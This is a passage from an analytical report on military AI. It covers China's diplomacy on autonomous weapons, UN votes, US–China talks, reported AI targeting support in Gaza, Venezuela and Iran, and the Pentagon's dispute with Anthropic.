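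These demands are much broader than the 2018 definition because they apply to "relevant weapon systems" generally, not just to weapons with five specific characteristics. They are also softer, since the ministry proposed dialogue, national regulation and eventually a "universal international regime" but did not repeat the call for a ban. In a part of the paper that concerned trade more than war, the ministry objected to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to "man-made barriers" in technology, phrases that Chinese officials commonly direct at American export controls.

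In the 2022 working paper, China again called for a ban and added a second category of weapons to be regulated instead. It said countries should prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which have all five characteristics. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the laws of war. China said countries should regulate these, each choosing its measures according to its "national situation".

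Many weapons fit neither category. Suppose a drone loses its radio link but keeps searching for tanks and attacks nothing else. It isn't "unacceptable", because it discriminates between targets and doesn't learn, but nobody can suspend it, so it isn't "acceptable" either. China offered no rule for such weapons, although they are far more plausible than an indiscriminate weapon that learns on its own.

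Seven European countries proposed a similar split in 2022 but defined the banned category differently. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They did not also require a weapon to be indiscriminate or capable of learning. The tank-hunting drone might still escape the ban because a commander launched it, but supporters of the European proposal could at least argue that it was covered.

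China also defended autonomy in the 2022 paper, arguing that it reduces a force's dependence on people and helps weapons survive in complex conditions. It said general prohibitions could damage countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and that military AI should reduce casualties among soldiers and protect civilians. An American official might have said similar things at the time.

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control again emphasized human control. In the Foreign Ministry's English text, the section on military AI requires people to take "ultimate responsibility" and weapons to remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Human control in this sense protects the chain of command from machines that act without authorization, which is a natural concern for an army that answers to a party. It does less to protect civilians when an officer has authorized a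 machine to attack them.

That part of the white paper omits the proposed ban. It states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and, in the same sentence, that it is advancing its "military intelligence" in line with global military trends. "Military intelligence" here appears to be a clumsy translation of intelligentization. Chinese officials don't regard their own programme as part of an arms race, but foreign defence ministries can hardly assume the same when they plan.

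### Votes and summits

China's record in wider forums is clearer than its definition of autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and a separate series of summits has produced non-binding texts on military AI.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague summit: call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
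| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | For |
| September 2024 | Seoul summit: blueprint for action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| December 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | For |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
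| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Did not oppose | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit: declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A later one, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed China among the countries that abstained on the later resolution, along with India, Israel, Iran and Ukraine, and observed that many of these countries were investing heavily in military AI.

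China's explanation is that the subject belongs in Geneva. Its *Working paper* (2025) called the conventional weapons convention "the most appropriate forum" and stressed the importance of consensus. The 2024 resolution had moved part of the discussion to New York by ordering informal consultations there in 2025, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). The case for Geneva is respectable, since a treaty that the main military powers reject would not restrain them. But requiring consensus also lets China support a ban in principle while relying on Russia or the United States to block it.

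The argument about which forum to use looked weaker in 2025. That year's resolution asked the Geneva group itself to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China still abstained, and the resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the text in November, some countries asked for separate votes on individual paragraphs. According to United Nations roll calls, China abstained even on the opening paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which only recalls the two earlier resolutions. It also abstained on the next paragraph, which affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons. China may have objected to that paragraph's mention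 of human rights law, since its own papers refer to humanitarian law and "other applicable international law". But its abstention on the opening paragraph suggests that it objected to the resolution as a whole more than to particular words. The United States voted for both paragraphs but voted against the resolution in December.

The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 versions, under President Biden. It also supported a broader resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, then opposed it in 2025. American diplomats said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). In practice, the resolution only provided for three days of discussion and a summary. China is not among the five opponents or five abstainers listed in the UN's account,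 which suggests that it voted in favour.

A third resolution of December 2025 called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, but China did not. By the end of 2025, China was less isolated at the UN than the United States, mainly because the United States had changed its position.

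The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits in 2023 to discuss all military AI, including decision support, which the Geneva talks largely leave aside. At The Hague, China and the United States both endorsed a vague call for responsible use. The United States also launched its own political declaration there, which dozens of countries later joined but China did not. In Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more specific blueprint that stressed, among other things, human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint.

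Neither China nor the United States joined the declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The Chinese delegation, led by a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, instead presented a concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". The likeliest reason for China's reluctance is in its 2025 white paper, which rejects rules "formulated by certain country blocs" as a substitute for universal ones. This objection fits the American declaration well but the summits less well, because China had endorsed the first summit.

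### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, more than a year after China cut off most high-level military contacts over Taiwan. They agreed to restore those contacts and to start government talks on the risks of advanced AI. They made no joint pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, although press reports before the meeting had predicted one. The talks therefore began without an agreed aim.

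The only round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side. They wanted to compare views on the dangers of advanced AI and raise what they called China's misuse of it. They had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology controls.

Those controls, especially those on advanced chips, were among China's main concerns. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to protest against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. It also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology, which would give developing countries a say and reduce American influence. The head of the foreign ministry's North America department led the delegation, which included officials from civilian agencies for technology, planning and internet regulation. These officials could discuss AI policy and US–China relations,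 but they were poorly placed to negotiate limits on what the PLA could build.

Both sides called the exchange constructive, but they issued no joint statement. The United States refused to discuss its chip controls, which was understandable because they existed partly to slow China's military AI. But the refusal kept the measure China minded most out of talks about the dangers of AI.

The talks' one concrete result came when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", wording very close to China's 2021 paper. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it. China had declined to endorse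 the Seoul blueprint two months before Lima, so it seems to have preferred giving the assurance directly to the American president.

China also accepted a narrower commitment. The three Western powers had promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an early-warning system used AI to classify a radar track as an incoming missile and a leader had six minutes to respond, a person would still decide, as both governments promised, but everything that person knew about the attack might have come from the software. The statement does not define human control or provide a way to check it.

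The promise was easy to make, since neither government had much reason to hand a launch decision to a machine, but it was still useful. Both governments had now committed to it publicly, and China had shown that it would accept a specific statement about military AI from a bilateral meeting. On conventional weapons and decision support, the two leaders agreed only on the need for prudence.

No second round followed, although officials were still discussing one in August 2024. Other disputes had interfered. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. On 2 December, about two weeks after Lima, the Biden administration tightened the chip controls again. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and did not revive the Geneva channel. Tariffs occupied both governments for much of that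 year. Neither announced that the dialogue was over, but it did not resume before Trump and Xi returned to the subject in 2026.

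## 2023 to 2026: what is known about AI in strikes on Gaza, Venezuela and Iran

The dispute over military AI in Gaza and Iran was about decision-support software. The autonomous weapons that diplomats debated in Geneva played little part in the wars that made military AI a public issue. Governments have confirmed a little about how they used decision-support software, and anonymous officers have told reporters much more. Many other claims are inferences, usually from how many targets a military struck and how quickly.

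### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023, a few weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October, the Israeli military described its Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) on its website. The system uses AI to recommend targets to an intelligence analyst. The military wrote that the goal was for the system's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. Eyal Zamir, while director-general of the defence ministry, called AI a "complete game-changer", according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace.

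The Gospel marks buildings and other structures, dozens of them in a single day according to Common Dreams. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that it generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation, and quoted a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory". These accounts describe the pace of the work, but they don't include the Gospel's error rate or how often analysts rejected its recommendations, and they contain little information about its data.

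Reporters have learned far more about Lavender, which marks people. Almost all of it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Their account fits a 2021 book published under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whose author argued for a machine that could turn masses of data into thousands of potential targets. The magazine identified the author as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book is good evidence that a senior officer wanted such a system, but it doesn't show how the army used one.

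According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software learned which characteristics they had in common. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for the same characteristics and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant (Fortune 2024, reporting on the investigation). Being in a chat group with a known militant raised a person's score, as did frequently changing phone or address. The last two signals can be misleading in a war, because people who flee bombing also change their address and sometimes lose their phone.

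Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which a person is treated as a target. Suppose 1,000 people score above 90, of whom 950 are militants, and another 1,000 score between 80 and 90, of whom 800 are militants. With the cut-off at 90, the list wrongly includes 50 people. If a commander who wants more targets lowers it to 80, the list doubles but the number of mistakes rises fivefold, to 250. Abraham's sources said that commanders demanded more targets and that the cut-off changed. At one point the list had about 37,000 names.

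Intelligence staff reportedly checked a sample by hand and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists wholesale. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true figure may be higher, because one source said that the training data had treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample did the same, they would have counted some wrongly listed civil defence workers as correct identifications.

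Human review apparently did little to correct this. Longreads (2024) reproduces the passage in which a source describes people acting as a "rubber stamp" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The officers checked sex because the armed groups don't recruit women as fighters. This check would catch women the software had marked by mistake, but not wrongly marked men. At that pace, five people could review all 37,000 names in about a working week, whereas spending 20 minutes on each name would require about 300 people to finish in the same time.

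Commanders made other decisions that probably mattered as much for the number of civilians killed. The officers described a third system, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Software may have found the man and tracked him to his house, but commanders chose to bomb homes. The officers also said that in the first weeks commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

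The Israeli military rejected much of this, though Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that it did not deny Lavender existed. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. According to Vision of Humanity, an analyst who accepts a target passes it to a more senior officer for confirmation. The rule and the testimony may both be accurate, since officers under pressure can skip a required examination.

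The six first-hand accounts agree, which is strong evidence that the system existed and that review was hasty early in the war. They are weaker evidence for exact numbers, because the 10 per cent figure comes from an internal check that outsiders can't inspect. They also don't show how many of the roughly 33,000 Palestinians whom Gaza's authorities had counted as dead by April 2024 were killed in strikes that began with a Lavender score.

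### Venezuela: one reported use

In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Washington Post reported that they used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in the raid, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. The Week doesn't explain what Claude did. It could have summarized intelligence reports or translated intercepted messages, but this is a guess based on what language models do well.

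Official confirmation is even vaguer. In an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", but the court did not list them in that passage. Software is unlikely to have chosen the raid's target, because the American government had decided which man it wanted long before planning the raid.

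### Iran: Maven and the language model inside it

American officials were more open about AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Gulf Times' *The integration of AI in US military* reports that before the war, they refused to say whether Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used AI in operations against Iran. They had acknowledged using image recognition for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and AI to locate rocket launchers in Yemen.

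Admiral Cooper, Central Command's chief, first spoke about AI tools in the Iran campaign in a video on 11 March, but he did not name any, as DefenseScoop noted. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said he had met teams using AI "every single day" to sift information and that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In an article republished by Jewish World Review, his spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the tools do not replace leaders "or make targeting decisions". Hawkins described target selection as a rigorous legal process that involves commanders. Central Command has thus confirmed that AI sorts its data and helps people decide faster, but denies that AI makes the decisions. It does not say in these statements which targets the software suggested.

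Reporters identified the main system as the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. According to Vision of Humanity, the current version uses machine-learning models to analyse radar, video and satellite images, classify what they detect and attach a confidence score. After somebody formally identifies a target, Maven suggests and ranks options for striking it, including which weapons to use. An officer then authorizes the strike or sends the file up for further approval.

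The Guardian, quoted in The Week, reported that Palantir's software also factors in weapon stocks and how weapons have performed against similar targets, and that it uses "automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". Legal review is useful because a lawyer can catch the targeting staff's mistakes. If one platform supplies both the recommendation and the first draft of the legal assessment, a mistake in its data will make the strike look both worthwhile and lawful.

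Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. According to Capital Brief, The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together provided "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" in Iran. Vision of Humanity describes a smaller role for Claude, turning intelligence reports into plain language. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the deployment resembled a chatbot more than a free-roaming agent. She said that Claude sits "on top" of existing software and isn't connected to "effectors", so it can't issue a command to a weapon.

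The accounts are compatible if older parts of Maven detected and ranked targets while Claude handled text. But a model that only handles text can still influence a strike. If it summarized 40 reports on a warehouse and left out the one that mentions a family living there, an officer reading the summary would see a stronger case for the strike than the reports support, and would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

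Pentagon officials have largely confirmed that Claude was used in the Iran operations. In March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Claude was therefore in use during at least the first weeks of the war, and other companies' models replaced it in Maven at some point before September.

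### What the strike counts can and can't show

Central Command said it struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April. Many people concluded that nobody could have reviewed so many targets properly.

The tempo of the strikes doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each, 1,000 targets take about 333 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters the size of Central Command could manage that. At 20 seconds per target, the time Lavender's users described, one person could review all 1,000 in under six hours.

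After the first day, the average fell to about 300 targets a day. Reviewing those for 20 minutes each would take one person 100 hours, or 12 to 13 eight-hour shifts. Reviews also involve several people, such as an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and a commander, and a difficult case can take far longer than 20 minutes. But if Central Command counts every hangar on an air base as a separate target, a single review could cover many of them.

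A figure from army exercises has caused similar confusion. In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had needed about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity converts this to one decision every 3.6 seconds, which is correct for the headquarters as a whole. If 20 people shared the work equally, however, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is still very little time to decide whether to bomb something. Vision of Humanity also treats Cooper's remark about cutting some processes to seconds as apparent confirmation that his forces had reached the goal. But Cooper was talking about processes in general, which could mean sorting satellite images rather than approving strikes.

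Advance target lists further weaken the inference that review was hasty. A military that expects a war picks many of its targets beforehand, especially ones that can't move, such as air bases, radars and missile factories. If American staff had already approved 900 of the first day's 1,000 targets over the previous year, they had only 100 left to review on the day, which would take about 33 staff hours at 20 minutes each. The opening day has the most dramatic number, but prepared targets were probably also most common then, so it is the worst day from which to infer hasty review.

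The tempo of later weeks is better evidence. American officers value Maven's speed in "selecting and reselecting targets" so that Iranian forces have no chance to recover, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A target list drawn up last year can't give the present location of a launcher that moved this morning, and the crew may move it again before a careful review is finished. If haste was a problem, it was probably worst with mobile targets like these, but Central Command's totals don't separate them from targets prepared in advance.

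### Civilian deaths and the school at Minab

The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that monitors Iran, recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, about 15 per cent of them children, according to Vision of Humanity's account from the spring. Dividing this figure by Central Command's total of 13,000 targets would not give a valid casualty rate, because that total leaves out Israel's strikes on Iran. The death toll is also not enough to work out what share of these civilians AI-supported strikes killed.

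The deadliest known incident was the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day. Later reports put the dead at 175, slightly above Iran's early count. The Trump administration first blamed Iran without offering evidence, as Chatham House pointed out, and then said it was investigating. The BBC, NPR, CBC and the New York Times each investigated and concluded that American forces had most likely carried out the strike.

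The New York Times also reported on a preliminary military inquiry. According to see.mv, a Maldivian news site that summarized the Times report, investigators believed Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once shared a compound with an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, but satellite images indicate that the two had been separate since 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list.

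A target list prepared in advance gives reviewers months to check each entry, but it also preserves old mistakes. In this case, nobody seems to have corrected information that was about ten years out of date. An army using paper maps could have made the same error. Software might have made it worse by giving the old entry a high priority, or prevented it if someone had used it to compare the entry with recent images. Senate Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether AI had helped select the target. Maven's role, if any, was still unconfirmed when Vision of Humanity discussed the case.

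### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While its software was in use in Iran, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could do with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025 and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. In the autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

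Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. As written, neither ban seems to cover a system that recommends targets for an officer to approve. Anthropic's policy for the military expressly allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The dispute was therefore more about what the Pentagon might do later than about what it had acknowledged doing in Venezuela or was about to do in Iran.

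Amodei opposed autonomous use mainly on technical grounds, telling the Pentagon that Anthropic's testing did not show Claude to be reliable enough for lethal decisions without human involvement. The Pentagon's response was about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were pressing four leading AI companies to accept the same terms.

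Each side has a point. Elected governments usually decide how to use the weapons they buy, and a commander has good reason to dislike a supplier's contract that forbids lawful uses. But an agreement to allow every lawful use could include the use that worried Anthropic, weapons that select their own targets, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would have to be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth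 also barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

The bombing of Iran began the next day. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the military was using Claude in the war despite the order. In court, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep receiving Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

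The courts have since split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had broken the first of those laws. Government lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models already in military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she found the wider punishment illegal.

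On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the second law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorized work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

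Michael said in September that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would move the rest by the end of the month. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. He also said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it.

According to Lin's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written restrictions and could not see how the military used its model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. The company therefore could not check from its own data what Claude did in Caracas or Iran. Outsiders depend on the military and on leaks for this information.

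### How far "AI-directed" fits

Calling a strike "AI-directed" implies that software chose the target and that people merely carried out the choice. The evidence for each claim varies widely from case to case.

| Case | Did software choose the target? | Did people do more than approve it? | Does "AI-directed" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel, Gaza | It recommended structures, by the military's account | Disputed | Possible but unproven |
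| Lavender, Gaza, early in the war | It marked people, by officers' accounts | Barely, by the same accounts | Largely, if the officers are right |
| Maduro raid | No evidence | Yes, political leaders chose him | No |
| Iran campaign | It helped rank an unknown share of targets | Yes, by Central Command's account | Not shown |
| Minab school | Unknown | Unknown | Not shown |

Lavender comes closest to being "AI-directed" because a 20-second check that the target is male adds almost nothing to the software's classification of him as a fighter. Even there, the label fits the army's selection of individuals better than the bombing as a whole. People decided what score made a man a target, how many bystanders could be killed and whether to attack him at home. Calling the whole campaign "AI-directed" would take some of the responsibility away from those who gave the orders.

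"AI-supported" accurately describes the Iran campaign, though not yet every strike in it. Critics are right that the stronger label could become accurate without anyone announcing it. The Stop Killer Robots campaign argues that such systems leave only a "dangerously thin" line between recommending a strike and carrying it out, because people tend to trust a machine's output. That tendency does not establish what officers did in March 2026. Chinese officials who began to criticize American military AI that month, and Chinese officers who studied the war for lessons, had the same incomplete record.

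Central Command could provide better evidence by publishing how many of Maven's recommendations officers rejected, how long they spent on the ones they accepted, and how many targets came from lists drawn up before the war. Cooper's account would look sound if officers rejected a third of the recommendations after long reviews. If they rejected one in a thousand, the critics would have a much stronger case, even though Cooper could still truthfully say that humans were in the loop.

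## March 2026: China's public criticism of American military AI

On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, a spokesman for China's defence ministry warned that military AI could escape human control. He was answering a question from a reporter, who cited reports that the Pentagon wanted technology companies to allow the military "unrestricted use" of their AI. The reporter also stated as fact that American forces had used AI "extensively" in Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published the exchange in Chinese and English, without naming the reporter, under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026).

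The spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, objected to unrestricted military use of AI, its use as a tool to violate other countries' sovereignty, its excessive influence on war decisions, and algorithms with power over life and death. He said that such choices erode ethical restraint and accountability in war and risk "technological runaway". He added that the dystopia in *The Terminator*, in which machines hunt the surviving humans, "could one day come true". The reporter had named the United States, but Jiang did not name it in his answer.

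Most of the principles in his answer were old. In the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), another spokesman, Wu Qian, had opposed using an AI advantage to harm other countries' sovereignty and called for weapons to stay under human control. But Wu was answering a question about a possible US–China agreement on military AI and talked mainly about cooperation, whereas by March 2026 the ministry was using similar principles to make an accusation against the United States.

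The two versions of Jiang's answer differ in a few places:

| Subject | Chinese, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| First objection | Pushing the militarization of AI without restriction | "unrestricted application of AI by the military" |
| Role of people | People should lead military uses of AI | "human primacy must be upheld" |
| Weapons | Not mentioned | "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control" |
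| What China opposes | Seeking "absolute military hegemony" | Pursuing "absolute military dominance" |

Leaving out the line about weapons was probably an editing choice, since the line appears in Wu's Chinese text and in China's 2025 submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. Still, foreign readers got a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did. The word "hegemony" is also a change from the UN submission, in which China opposed seeking absolute military "advantage". Any army, including the PLA, might want an advantage, but "hegemony" is what Chinese officials accuse the United States of seeking.

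### The four objections and the evidence

The first objection is partly right. The Pentagon had told Anthropic to give up its restrictions on Claude, but it asked for "all lawful uses", which would leave American law and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons in force. According to an editorial in The Guardian, the Pentagon also said it had no interest in using the technology for surveillance or autonomous killing.

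The Pentagon kept to this position with other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to *Drawing the Line* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. So "unrestricted" fairly describes what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers, but it describes the law poorly. The law may not restrain the Pentagon much, though, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Jiang did not say whether a Chinese company could refuse the PLA anything.

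The evidence supports China's sovereignty complaint about the operations better than its complaint about AI. American forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas, reportedly with some help from Claude, but a government that considers the raid a violation of Venezuelan sovereignty would think the same if the planners had used no AI. AI matters to this objection if it makes such operations easier and therefore more common. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for Venezuela or Iran.

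China had raised the sovereignty objection long before either operation. In a 2021 position paper, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed using "advantages in AI technology" to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Since China regards Taiwan as its territory, the same words could cover American forces that used AI to help defend the island. More recently, the Pentagon had reportedly been discussing with AI companies a plan to use AI tools to search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses. When a reporter asked about the plan a week before Jiang's statement, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

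Jiang's third objection, to AI's excessive influence on war decisions, comes closest to what American forces were doing. It also goes further than China's diplomacy on autonomous weapons, because the ban China proposed in Geneva would not cover any decision-support software. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials described Maven as picking out priority targets, which is good evidence that AI had some influence.

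It is much harder to establish whether the influence was excessive. AFP's *Questions over AI capability as tech guides Iran strikes* (2026) noted on 7 March that the exact uses were still unconfirmed. Outside experts worried mainly about speed. In *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), the political geographer Craig Jones described AI that recommends targets faster than "the speed of thought". In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), published on the day of Jiang's statement, Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI said commanders faced "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". If Sylvia is right, commanders could feel this pressure even when the software's recommendations are good and a person checks each one.

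The Chinese phrase for "war decisions", 战争决策, can mean decisions made during a war or the decision to start one. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) lists planning, targeting support and battlefield simulations among Claude's uses. Simulations could in principle affect whether a president goes to war, but there is no public evidence that they affected Trump's decision. Jiang also gave no threshold for "excessively". Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, the head of a PLA engineering university, wants AI to automate decisions in real time, which would surely exceed any threshold Jiang could have had in mind.

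The last objection, that algorithms could hold the power of life and death, has the least support in the two operations the reporter asked about. The Chinese expression, 生杀大权, is an old term for a ruler's power to kill or spare. No public evidence shows that software had such power in Caracas or Iran, and Central Command denies that it did in Iran. Jiang would have had a much stronger case with Lavender, the Israeli system whose users described spending 20 seconds checking each target. Neither he nor the reporter mentioned Gaza or Israel, even though Israel was bombing Iran alongside the United States.

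His point about accountability holds even when a person makes the final decision. On 3 March, the Soufan Center had already called accountability for AI-assisted targeting unclear. If an officer approves a bad recommendation, the officer can blame the software, its developer can blame the data, and the data's supplier can say the officer should have checked. China usually answers that people bear final responsibility, but that doesn't settle which of the three should bear it.

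### Human control, with military AI

Jiang said that people should lead the military uses of AI. He assumed that armies would use it and did not ask anyone to give it up. The Chinese delegation had been more explicit five weeks earlier at the summit in A Coruña, saying that China "will advance military intelligentization", according to Geopolitechs.

Chinese officials said much the same for the rest of the year. *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports that in June Shen, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend. In August, according to RT en Español's *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026), a spokesman for Jiang's ministry said China would gradually build an "intelligent military system",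 a phrase Xi had used at the Politburo session a few days earlier. Jiang did not define "human control", and an army can follow both him and Xi if the term is interpreted loosely enough.

### What foreign and Chinese readers were told

Xinhua published an English report, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), by early evening on 11 March. It reproduced all four objections but left out *The Terminator*. Foreign editors gave the film prominence. The Kenyan site Citizen Digital put it in the headline of its version of an AFP story, *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*, and a Pakistani newspaper put it directly under the headline of AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026).

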